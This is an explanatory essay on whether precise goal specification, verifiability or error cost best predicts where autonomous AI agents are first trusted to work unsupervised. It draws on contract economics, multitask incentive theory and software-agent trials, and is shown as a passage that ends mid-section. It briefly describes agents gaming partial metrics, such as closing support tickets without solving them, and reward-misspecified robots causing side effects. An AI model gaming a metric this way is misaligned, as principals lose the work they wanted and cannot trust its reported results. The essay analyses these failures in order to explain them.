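# Do precisely specified goals predict where autonomous AI agents succeed first?

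## What a precise goal is, and when an agent counts as accepted

An autonomous AI agent is a software system that pursues a given goal by choosing and carrying out many steps without a person approving each one. These agents now write software, answer customers' complaints and drive taxis, with varying amounts of human help. Forecasters disagree about which kinds of work they will take over first.

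One view is that agents are accepted first where the people who assign the work can say exactly what they want, such as a trailer moved from one depot to another rather than a marketing plan that "feels right". Others put more weight on whether someone can easily check the result, how much harm a mistake does, or whether the client and the agent can work out the goal as they go.

Part of the disagreement comes from people using the same terms to mean different things. People call a task "well defined" when it has exact instructions, but also when it has a test at the end or takes place in a closed environment. They say a technology "works" after a staged demonstration, and say so again years later when it has a million customers.

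### Principals, agents and instructions

The *principal* is the person or organisation that assigns the work and stands to benefit from it. The term comes from economics, where the "principal-agent problem" is the trouble that arises when the agent's motives differ from the principal's. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that such an agent may put its own ends first and withhold information. An AI agent with no conflicting motive can also miss what the principal wants if the instructions don't specify it.

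AI companies use the word "principal" more widely. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, the principals include Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on the model and the people who type in requests. These parties can want different things, as can an employer and an employee. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the output. In the paper's model, delegation can benefit the worker while harming the institution, because the two attach different values to success, failure and effort.

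"Agent" is defined even more loosely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that no agreed definition exists and counts any AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages. This includes systems that stop for permission before every step, which are not autonomous in the sense used here. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent may have to ask before each action, while one that can only call a calculator may run unattended.

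A *goal specification* is what the principal states in advance about the desired result, its limits, the inputs and the context. These four categories come from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which built its experiments by deleting such details from tasks that agents could otherwise do.

### One job, stated with rising precision

A sales director tells an agent, "Send the sales report to the team." A colleague of ten years might need no further instruction, but a newcomer, human or AI, would have to guess at nearly everything. The director can remove one kind of guess at a time by adding detail to the request.

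- **Goal** (what to deliver, and what counts as done): "Send a two-page PDF showing last month's sales by region. The job is finished when everyone on the team has it."
- **Constraint** (the rules and thresholds): "Leave out customers' names, flag any region more than 10% below target, and send it before nine on Monday."
- **Input** (the data, files and tools to use): "Take the figures from the finance department's closed accounts, not from the spreadsheet the sales staff keep."
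- **Context** (the local knowledge needed to read the instruction correctly): "'The team' means the eleven regional managers, not the whole department. They read email and ignore the chat channel."

*Underspecification* means that the agent lacks the information it needs to tell the wanted result from other results that fit its instructions. Whether a request is underspecified depends on the agent as well as on the wording. An agent that can look up the regional managers in the company directory needs less detailed instructions than one that cannot. Pu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for requests that nobody could fulfil without the missing facts, and use "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several valid readings. The distinction matters little to a principal who gets the wrong report.

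Even the long version of the director's request is incomplete. It does not specify what the agent should do if one region's figures are missing, or that the managers should not receive a draft containing the agent's working notes. Anthropic calls such standards "background desiderata", meaning preferences that people hold but might not mention even if asked to spell out their aims. Its example is a programmer who wants a bug fixed and assumes the code will stay in the same programming language. No specification lists every such preference, so precision is always a matter of degree.

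If an agent acts in the world, its principal also has to set limits on what it may do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, requires an agreed "scope of autonomy" that covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must pause. In one example, a user planning a business trip to London names the dates, the departure airport and the part of town for the hotel. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes the other details, including non-stop flights, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections. The assistant therefore drafts much of the final specification, and the user only has to approve it.

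A precise instruction can still be the wrong one. "Email the full customer ledger to every employee by noon" leaves an agent almost nothing to guess, but following it would be a mistake. Pu and colleagues found a milder example when they deleted details from tasks. Without its age range, a request for all users between 18 and 34 is still complete and clear, but it asks for something else.

### Four properties that people run together

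Tasks differ in how precisely the principal states the goal. They also differ in *verifiability*, which is how easily and reliably someone can check the finished result, whether or not anyone stated the goal well beforehand. Two other properties are how restricted the setting is and how serious a mistake would be. In everyday tasks, such as a sum on a worksheet, the four often go together, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one to another. Looking at jobs that have just one helps to separate their effects.

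Clearing a valley of landmines has the exact goal of leaving no mines. But checking the result means searching the whole valley again, the terrain varies from one metre to the next, and a mistake can kill someone.

A police negotiator might be ordered only to calm an angry crowd. The order doesn't define calm or specify a method, the street is open to the public, and a mistake may start a riot. But anyone watching can tell within minutes whether the negotiator has succeeded.

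A judge passing sentence works in a tightly restricted setting, with fixed rules on who may speak, when, and about what, but the instruction to reach a just sentence is still vague. No later test can show that four years was right and five was wrong, and an error can take away part of a person's life.

A request such as "suggest some directions the company might explore" is vague, its subject is unlimited and nobody can score the answers. Its only advantage is that a bad suggestion wastes no more than the minute it takes to read.

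Tomašev and colleagues draw finer distinctions, listing constraints, verifiability, criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are), reversibility (how far someone can undo the effects) and subjectivity (how far success depends on taste) as separate task characteristics. The instructions for drafting an email and for sending it may be equally exact, but only the drafting is reversible. Reversibility is also easy to confuse with oversight. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the two: whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and how practical it is to roll back, while whether a person must approve it first depends on how the designers set up the controls. For example, requiring a manager to approve a database deletion adds oversight but doesn't make the deletion reversible.

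For automated driving, engineers write the restrictions on the setting into a formal document, the operational design domain (ODD), which lists the roads, weather and speeds the system is designed to handle. An ODD can specify the setting down to the street corner without making the passenger's or shipper's goal any more precise.

### When an agent counts as accepted

*Tolerated autonomy* means regular paid or routine use, without a person supervising each action, that customers and regulators consent to. This is a stricter standard than use alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 73% of the actions agents took through its public API had a human in the loop in some way. The estimate is rough because an AI model judged each action in isolation, and all the actions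 came from one company's customers.

Feng and colleagues sort agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Tolerated autonomy begins at about "approver", where the user has to step in only when the agent meets a problem it cannot resolve. A programmer who has switched off approval prompts is still supervising if they watch every line, ready to stop the agent, but not if they leave it running while they go to lunch.

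An agent that asks people for help can still meet the definition, but that help can hide how much a service depends on them. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks's annual review of his own technology forecasts, describes the power cut that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025. Cars belonging to Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Some of them asked remote staff to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo's service still counts as tolerated autonomy because nobody oversees each driving decision. But a service that needs human help every few minutes will struggle to grow, and Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis make money.

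The definition includes consent because an agent may be able to do a task without being allowed to. A self-driving truck, for example, may be legal in one state and illegal in the next, even though its ability is the same in both. In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak, which develop self-driving trucks, received the first permits to test autonomous trucks in California. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the permits came days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed.

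A forecaster who talks about "when agents arrived" in a domain of work might mean any of three dates. The *first demonstration* is the day an agent first does the job, perhaps only once, on a chosen route, with engineers standing by. The *first unsupervised service* is the day tolerated autonomy begins for some real customers. *Use at scale* begins when agents do a substantial share of the domain's work. That share has no natural threshold, so anyone who uses this date has to specify one.

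Which of two domains comes first can depend on the milestone used. Suppose one agent first books business travel on a conference stage in 2020, gets its first unsupervised customers in 2026 and handles most corporate trips by 2028. Another first settles insurance claims in a laboratory in 2022, runs unsupervised at one insurer in 2024 and reaches most insurers in 2031. Travel comes first in demonstration and in widespread use, but insurance claims come first in unsupervised use. A forecaster could therefore find a milestone that supports either order.

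Brooks makes the same complaint about technology forecasts in general. He says people treat research ideas, hype, large deployments and economy-wide change as if they moved at the same speed, when their speeds are very different. Autonomous vehicles show how wide the gaps are. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Freight is much further behind. Aurora's autonomous vehicles had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026 (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026), and its manufacturing partner was aiming for a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026).

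A service can also start and then stop. According to Brooks, the robotaxi company Cruise was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major American city. Its owner, General Motors, suspended it in late 2023 and disbanded it in December 2024. For a claim about *acceptance*, the start of unsupervised service is the most useful of the three dates, provided the service lasts, because a demonstration requires nobody's trust and growth to scale also depends on factories, finance and the price of the alternative.

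### A simple delegation condition

Some arithmetic shows how the four properties trade off against each other. The condition below is an illustration, and every figure in it is invented. Handing a task to an agent pays when

**s > [u(1 − du) + e(1 − de)] × L**

Here s is the saving per task, net of the cost of checking. The term u is the chance that the agent aims at the wrong result, and e is the chance that it aims at the right result but fails to deliver it. The terms du and de are the chances that someone catches these two kinds of mistake, respectively, before they do harm, and L is the loss when a mistake gets through. The bracket gives the chance of an uncaught mistake, so the right-hand side is the expected loss per task.

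OpenAI makes the same distinction between u and e. An assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files has the wrong goal, while one that interprets a medical question correctly but gives the wrong dose has made an execution error. Better instructions mostly lower u, while a restricted setting mostly lowers e because fewer unexpected things happen in it. Verifiability affects du, de and the cost of checking, which is already deducted from s.

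| Invented task | s | u | du | e | de | L | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code fix | $40 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.95 | $500 | $12.50 |
| Draft memo | $5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | $20 | $1.00 |
| Truck trip | $300 | 0 | n/a | unknown | 0 | $10 million | must stay below $300 |

For the code fix, the chance of an uncaught mistake is 0.1 × 0.2 plus 0.1 × 0.05, or 2.5%. At $500 per uncaught mistake, the expected loss is $12.50, well under the $40 saved. Automated tests catch most botched repairs, but they are worse at catching a well-executed repair of the wrong thing, so du is lower than de. A perfectly clear goal would cut the expected loss by $10. Raising du to 0.95 without clarifying the instructions would cut it by $7.50.

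The memo is by far the worst specified of the three, and the agent misreads the request 40% of the time. Delegating it is still worthwhile because the principal reads the draft, usually sees the problem, and loses little if they miss it. The expected loss is $1, while delegation saves $5. Perfect instructions would be worth only 80 cents. If the memo went to an important client and a mistake cost $500, the expected loss would be $25, and the principal should write it without the agent.

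The truck's goal could hardly be more exact, so u is zero. But nobody can catch a mistake before the crash does harm, so de is also zero, which leaves e × $10 million. For that to stay below $300, e must be under 0.00003, or about one disaster in 33,000 trips, and rewriting the delivery order does not help meet that limit.

Huang and colleagues include several factors that the simple condition leaves out. In their model, a worker who finds an AI error has to redo the task, and that effort counts against delegation. In the simple condition, it has to be subtracted from s. They also allow for failures by the person who would otherwise do the job. Human truck drivers crash too, so if L is the same for both, the agent's permitted disaster rate is the human rate plus one in 33,000. In both their model and the simple condition, the best choice tends to be all or nothing, so a small improvement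 in someone's ability to spot errors can shift a task from manual work to full delegation. A domain may therefore stay just below the threshold for delegation for years and then cross it quickly.

The condition also wrongly treats its terms as independent. A director who writes down "eleven regional managers, before nine on Monday" states the goal more clearly, which lowers u. The same words give anyone a checklist for checking the result, which raises du. The time spent writing them reduces s.

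## The case that precise goals bring autonomy first

An AI model can get better at sending reports and still not know whom a sales director means by "the team". In the delegation condition above, the chance of botching the right task, e, falls as models improve. The chance of aiming at the wrong result, u, depends partly on facts that the principal may never have passed on. If u falls more slowly than e, u will increasingly determine which work people hand over.

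The strongest argument for expecting precise goals to bring autonomy first is that an agent without shared background can act safely only on what its principal has told it. This holds even if vague work is no harder. An agent may be able to write a marketing plan its principal would love and fifty the principal would hate, but have no way to tell them apart. So principals should first delegate work whose aims they can write down.

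This argument draws on ideas that predate modern AI. Economists have long studied what happens when one party works for another under incomplete instructions, and which tasks machines have taken over from people.

### Contracts with gaps

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2016) traced his work on incomplete contracts to the summer of 1983. He and fellow economist Sanford Grossman wondered why one firm would ever buy another when it could sign a contract with it, which was a question about the limits of contracts.

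A complete contingent contract would fix what the agent receives for every action in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give several reasons why people rarely write one. They can't foresee everything, drafting terms for unlikely events costs more than it is worth, and some events leave no evidence that a court could check. Sometimes the parties choose to wait until they know more. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 is incomplete, because neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hart and Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka add in *More Is Less* (2024) that contracts often omit events that the parties could both foresee and describe, so limited foresight and drafting costs can't be the whole explanation.

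In the early theory of incomplete contracts, control of an asset should go to the party whose choices on matters the contract leaves open have more effect on the parties' joint profit. When a principal delegates a task to an AI agent, it also delegates every decision that the instructions leave open. An order to move a trailer between two depots leaves few decisions about the aim, while "take care of our marketing" leaves nearly all of them.

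Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the same reasoning to reward functions, the scoring rules that tell a learning system how good each outcome is. They argue that designers leave gaps in rewards for much the same reasons that lawyers leave gaps in contracts, and that better engineering won't remove them all. Their main example, borrowed from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward covers only boxes, whereas a human mover whose contract also covered only boxes would walk around it.

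The mover's contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows that courts, customs and other people's opinions add implied terms to it. If she breaks the vase, she may lose future work, feel ashamed or have to pay for the damage. The robot has no access to any of this, so it has only the written goal to follow.

That example shows why precise goals might bring autonomy first, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use it to argue that researchers should build machines that can work out what a community would condemn, because they think complete goals are usually impossible. Language models can now partly do this because they have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so a current agent probably wouldn't need a warning about the vase.

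The remaining claim is narrower and concerns local knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase. They also imagine that the patients consider the vase sacred and believe breaking it would slow their recovery. An agent can't tell which of these situations it is in from general knowledge of manners. The precise-goals view is therefore most plausible where success depends on facts about one client, office or project that the agent can't look up.

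### Why employees can work under vague instructions

One objection is that vague goals don't stop people from delegating work. People start jobs every day with instructions far too vague for a contract, such as "Help the finance team," and most offices depend on this.

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, modelled the choice between a sales contract and an employment contract, and asked what limits the parties would put on an employer's authority. Under a sales contract, the parties fix the task before they know what conditions will be like. An employment contract lets the employer choose the task afterwards, which is more flexible but also lets the employer demand something unpleasant. Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2012) studied this trade-off in an experiment in *Use and Abuse of Authority*.

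The experiment had three possible tasks and two equally likely states of the world. The table shows the surplus from each arrangement in experimental points, calculated as the principal's revenue minus the agent's cost of doing the work. The averages weight the two states equally.

| Arrangement | Surplus in state 1 | Surplus in state 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 fixed in advance | 160 | 30 | 95 |
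| Task 2 fixed in advance | 40 | 160 | 100 |
| Employer picks the efficient task | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Employer always picks task 3 | 60 | 100 | 80 |

Waiting to choose the task yields 60 points more than the best fixed instruction if the employer chooses well. But a selfish employer will demand task 3, because it brings the employer the most revenue in both states. Task 3 reduces the worker's payoff by 130 points, so the two end up with less in total than they would with a fixed task.

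The main reply to the objection is that a vague employment contract is useful because the employer can fill in the details later. An employer can tell someone to "help the finance team" on Monday and correct how they do it on Tuesday. An autonomous agent takes many steps between one instruction and the next, so its principal has fewer chances to correct it.

Fixing the task in advance is not enough, though. "Do task 2" is a precise instruction, but in state 1 it wastes most of the available surplus. If the agent could observe the state, the instruction "do task 1 in state 1 and task 2 in state 2" would yield the full 160, but the experiment ruled out such contracts. For an autonomous agent, it is therefore more useful to specify the result and how it depends on circumstances than to give an exact list of steps, which can fail as soon as conditions change.

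Employers also rely on trust and shared norms. When participants in the experiment couldn't recognise one another from round to round, employers with open authority demanded the exploitative task about half the time, although they had almost always announced that they wouldn't. Workers grew wary, and employment contracts settled at about 40% of deals. When participants could recognise one another and build a relationship, the share was above 80%.

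With AI the fear is mostly reversed, since principals worry about what the agent will do with its freedom. The experiment therefore can't show how much people will trust machines, but it does suggest that open-ended arrangements depend on a record of good conduct, which an AI agent could also build up. Simon (1991) returned to the subject forty years later in *Organizations and Markets*, which named identification, authority and coordination among the mechanisms that make organisations work. Employees who identify with their employer take on its aims and can often guess what it would want in a case that nobody has discussed.

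The reply is good, but weaker now than when machines had no information about human norms. It also weakens if an agent can ask questions during the work, or if its principal can easily review a short run, correct it and start another, because the agent then has some of an employee's advantages. How far the precise-goals view holds depends on how much correction a principal can give before delegation stops saving time.

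### Rules that people cannot write down

The best precedent for this view seems to come from the history of computers. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers replace people in "routine" tasks, which they defined as those a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules. Their earliest example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards.

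Autor and colleagues tested the idea by combining descriptions of what American jobs required with census and survey data on who held those jobs from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more work that required analysis or dealing with others. The shift was largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. It also appeared within occupations and at every level of education, so rising education couldn't explain most of it. There was little sign of the shift in those same industries in the 1960s, before computers were widespread.

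Many ordinary tasks were hard to automate this way because nobody could write the rules. In 2003, Autor and colleagues gave driving through a city and reading a scrawled cheque as examples of such nonroutine work. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A driver, for example, can steer through traffic without being able to explain how. Autor later called this problem "Polanyi's paradox".

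But in both examples the goal is clear. The passenger wants to reach an address, and the bank wants to know the amount on the cheque. People couldn't state the method for doing either. The history of routine work is therefore evidence that explicit methods brought automation first, but it doesn't show that explicit goals did.

Machine learning has reduced the need to specify a method. Engineers can now train a system on examples or reward it for good results instead of writing rules for each movement, and robotaxis carry passengers through San Francisco as a result. Training still needs a target, such as correct answers, a score or people's judgements. A defender of precise goals can argue that the bottleneck has moved from specifying the method to specifying the goal. That is plausible, but the data from 1960 to 1998 can't confirm it, because computers of that period needed both.

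Polanyi's paradox, that people know more than they can tell, may apply to goals too. A client who can't describe the logo they want may recognise it immediately. If people can judge results that they can't specify, an agent can show them drafts until one is right. This supports the rival view, sometimes called "verifier's law", that AI advances fastest where results are easy to check.

Autor and colleagues also noted that a machine needn't reproduce everything a person does to take over the work. Cash machines replaced many of bank tellers' functions without verifying signatures or making polite conversation. So automation often takes over the part of a job that people can specify and leaves the rest to staff.

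### When an exact goal covers only part of the job

Splitting a job this way has a danger that economists have studied in human workers, who may neglect the parts of a job their employer can't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't measure. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her pupils the test answers.

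The mechanism is easiest to see with a builder who is remodelling a kitchen. Suppose that the builder is happy to work ten hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between *speed*, which the homeowner can measure against the schedule, and *care*, which the homeowner can't measure. Let the value of a day's work be

**V = $100 × √(hours on care × hours on speed)**

The figures are invented, but the set-up follows one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's models. If the homeowner asks for an even split, the builder has no reason to refuse, and five hours on each produce $500 of value.

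Now the homeowner offers a bonus of $5 for each hour's worth of progress on the schedule. An hour of care earns the builder nothing extra, while an hour of speed earns $5, so the builder moves every hour to speed:

| Hours on care | Hours on speed | Value of the day's work | Builder's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $500 | $25 |
| 2 | 8 | $400 | $40 |
| 1 | 9 | $300 | $45 |
| 0 | 10 | $0 | $50 |

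The builder finishes the kitchen on schedule, but it is worthless. A smaller bonus wouldn't help, because even one cent an hour makes speed the better choice for the builder. The homeowner does best by paying a fixed wage with no bonus.

Real builders are less extreme. The result assumes that the builder gets no satisfaction from careful work and that a job done without care is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that if two kinds of effort support each other, the case for rewarding the measurable one becomes stronger. But whenever two parts of a job compete for attention, a stronger reward for one takes effort from the other.

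The same thing can happen with an AI agent, even though it doesn't want the $5, when developers train it on a score that covers only part of the job or a principal gives it such a score as its goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that "get coffee" is two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. In driving, designers can easily reward a fast trip without speeding or crashing, but rewarding the agent for letting other drivers merge is much harder. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may sometimes need to reward speed less than they could, or leave out an easily measured target.

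The theory that supports the precise-goals view also implies an important limit on it. Making one part of a goal precise while leaving out the rest can make delegation more dangerous. "Close fifty support tickets a day" is far more exact than "look after our customers", but it is a worse instruction for an unsupervised agent, which could meet it by closing tickets without solving anything. For autonomy to be safe, the goal has to cover what matters, or at least whatever the agent wouldn't otherwise protect.

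Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another. Applied to AI, this would give the agent the measurable job and leave the other to a person. The remedy fails when the tasks can't be separated. For example, a machine operator can't easily make a colleague responsible for not straining the machine.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also offer some evidence that clear standards make it safer to give workers strong incentives and let them work independently. Contracts for commercial buildings commonly include incentives for finishing on time, while contracts for home remodelling rarely do, even though delays are common and disruptive. They think this is because commercial construction is more standardised, so its buyers can specify and monitor quality. Other researchers had found that electronics firms were more likely to employ their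 own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. Both patterns fit the precise-goals view, but they fit equally well or better with the view that checking matters most. Commercial construction clients can both specify quality and check it, and the sales evidence is only about measurement.

### Three predictions that could fail

To test this view, forecasters have to judge how clear a goal is before they know whether agents achieved it. Otherwise the argument is circular, because people tend to call a job "well defined" once a machine can do it. One way to judge clarity is to give the same instructions to several competent outsiders and see how often they would accept the same results as finished. The outsiders should also ask whether those results would satisfy the principal, since they might all agree that an agent had closed fifty tickets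 as instructed, even if the principal would be dissatisfied with how it closed them.

If two kinds of work are about equally hard for machines, equally risky and equally easy to check, the one with the clearer goal should reach unsupervised service first. A single exception wouldn't refute this prediction. It would fail if work with vaguer goals regularly came first in such comparisons, or if knowing how clear the goals were didn't improve forecasts that already accounted for risk and ease of checking. Some domains with exact goals wait decades for autonomy because the work is technically difficult or illegal. These cases don't show that clarity is useless, but they do make it a poor guide to when autonomy will arrive.

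**If precise goals bring autonomy first, people will delegate the clearer tasks within a domain first, and agents will do better on them.** A software company, for instance, would hand over a specified bug fix before the design of a new product. Experiments can test whether clarity improves performance by giving the same agent the same task with and without some of the details. Clear instructions would matter less than this prediction implies if the missing details made little difference, or if agents did just as well without them whenever they had a good test to run against their work. Records of what people delegate can test whether clearer tasks go first. If users handed over vague requests as readily as exact ones and were content with the results, that would count against the prediction.

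**If precise goals bring autonomy first, people should make goals explicit before agents work unsupervised.** Companies preparing to use agents should first write down the standards, exceptions and priorities that their staff had kept in their heads. Dated contracts, manuals and instructions can show whether they did. The prediction would fail if agents typically entered unsupervised service under loose goals and detailed rules were added later in response to complaints and accidents, or if principals and agents usually settled the goal during the work. A vehicle's operational design domain isn't evidence for the view, because it restricts the setting, not the goal.

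## The case that checking and the cost of mistakes matter more

The prediction that agents will succeed first at work with clearer goals applies only to jobs that are equally risky and equally easy to check. Some forecasters think that risk and ease of checking mostly determine the order in which agents succeed at different jobs, and that clear goals make little further difference.

In the delegation condition, people who emphasise checking focus on the chance of catching a mistake, while people who emphasise risk focus on the loss if it isn't caught.

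### From what people can specify to what they can check

In a 2025 post that MarketNews reprinted, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that "Software 1.0 easily automates what you can specify", while Software 2.0 "easily automates what you can verify". Software 1.0 is code that programmers write by hand, which suits the rule-following work that Autor and colleagues studied. Software 2.0 is a neural network that learns its own method by training towards an objective. Karpathy says this training requires an environment where the system can make many attempts, start again after each one and get a reward for good ones (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025).

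In July 2025, another AI researcher, Jason Wei, made a similar argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He starts with tasks that take much longer to do than to check, such as a Sudoku puzzle, which might take an hour to solve but only a minute or two to check. According to his "verifier's law", the ease of training an AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He expects AI to solve all tasks that are "possible to solve and easy to verify".

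Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable. One task that has all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and tests them by computer, has worked on problems of this kind.

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees which solutions are good. Here, a smaller outer hexagon is better as long as the eleven fit inside.
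- **Fast to verify:** a check takes a few seconds, because a program can measure the hexagon and test the fit.
- **Scalable to verify:** many checks can run at once.
- **Low noise:** the score closely follows real quality. The hexagon's size is exactly what the mathematician wants to reduce.
- **Continuous reward:** solutions can be ranked, so a slightly smaller hexagon gets a slightly better score.

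These properties matter because, in reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. If a check takes ten seconds and a developer runs a thousand at once, the model can get 8.64 million scored attempts a day. A company that runs one marketing campaign at a time and waits three months for the sales figures gets four scored attempts a year.

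Wei's main evidence is AI's record on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties, and AI has solved most of them. But he points out that a benchmark without these properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. *Benchmarking real work* similarly argues that measurements of AI progress include too few "fuzzy" tasks, which it defines as tasks where the goal is unclear or it is hard to tell whether the agent has met a known goal.

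The two sources of fuzziness match the precise-goals view and the checking view, but verifier's law partly combines them. If everyone agrees which solutions are good, the goal is already fairly clear. If a program does the scoring, someone has written the standard in code, which is about as exact as a goal specification can be. Both views therefore imply that agents will succeed early at many of the same tasks.

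Whether a goal can be specified precisely and whether the result can be checked differ most on work like designing a logo, where a client can recognise a good result but not describe it. Even where one person's judgement is enough to accept or reject a piece of work, human judgements are less useful for training because they are slower and less consistent than a program's.

### Software that an agent can test as it works

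Large software projects give a rough idea of how much checking helps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt considered software engineering jobs that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizon on these jobs to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. By April 2026 he thought it was about 20 times as long, and that well over 100 times was plausible. He estimated that public models with a good set-up could complete these jobs half the time at a length somewhere between a month and several years of human work. These are one researcher's estimates, based on demonstrations and his own trials.

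Greenblatt thinks checking helps at two stages. During training, developers can reward a model for passing tests and use the results to decide which training methods to keep. While working, the agent can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat. It may make many poor decisions, but most of them cause tests to fail, and few ruin the project.

Greenblatt thinks performance drops sharply between jobs that the agent can check itself and jobs that only its developers can check in training, and that it drops much less from there to jobs that are hard for anyone to check. For example, developers can use an exam's secret answer key to train a model, but the model can't use the key to check its answers during the exam. If Greenblatt is right, forecasters should pay more attention to whether an agent can test its work on the job than Wei's argument about training suggests.

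Easy checks also make unreliable agents more useful. An agent that succeeds half the time is a bad choice for a job that nobody will check, but if a test can identify the failures, the user can have the agent try again. Four independent attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). The real figure would be lower, because attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason.

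Greenblatt tried his set-up on two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. Their code was poor and they tended to stop too early, but further rounds of work made up for many of their bad choices. They did much worse on an AI research task that was also easy to check, making between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. Greenblatt blamed their weakness at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. This was a single task, and it involved improving something people had already optimised heavily, but it suggests that an easy check isn't enough when small repairs won't solve the problem.

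The software trials don't separate the effect of checking from the effect of clear goals. Greenblatt spent one or two hours writing guidance on what the agents should pursue and which measures they should use. He also says the cycle of testing and repair suits many "very well-specified" tasks.

A demonstration by Google has the same problem. In May 2026 the company announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that this prompt was "many thousands of lines" long. Google didn't release the prompt, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from detailed instructions.

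Greenblatt found agents especially good at writing a replacement for an existing program. The old program defines the goal, and an agent can test the replacement by running both programs and comparing the results. This success could therefore count as evidence for either view.

Speeding up a full-scale AI training run is a better test of the two views. The goal of training an equally good model in less time is fairly clear, so on the precise-goals view this work should be a good early candidate. But the only way to check many of the changes is with another expensive run, so Greenblatt leaves it out of the category where he expects agents to do exceptionally well.

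### When checking costs more than the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the argument to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on scarce human time. They model the second cost as

**cost to verify = w × t ÷ S**

Here w is the checker's wage, t is the time until the result's true quality becomes apparent, and S is the checker's relevant experience. Take a novice with S = 1 who earns $100 an hour. A coding error that shows up after 36 seconds, or 0.01 hours, costs $1 to verify. A hiring decision, which may take 500 working hours to prove right or wrong, costs $50,000 to verify.

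A veteran with S = 10 can foresee much of how the new employee will turn out. At $300 an hour, the veteran reduces the cost to $15,000. But if veterans are so scarce that they earn $1,200 an hour, the cost rises to $60,000, and the novice would be cheaper. These figures are invented, but the model allows for experts' wages to rise faster than their speed.

Catalini and colleagues include the 500 hours of waiting in the cost of checking, although no employer pays someone to wait, because someone remains responsible for an undetected error until it comes to light. They call this period "the duration of liability". Their cost of checking therefore already includes some of the cost of mistakes.

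Comparing the two costs gives four zones of work:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

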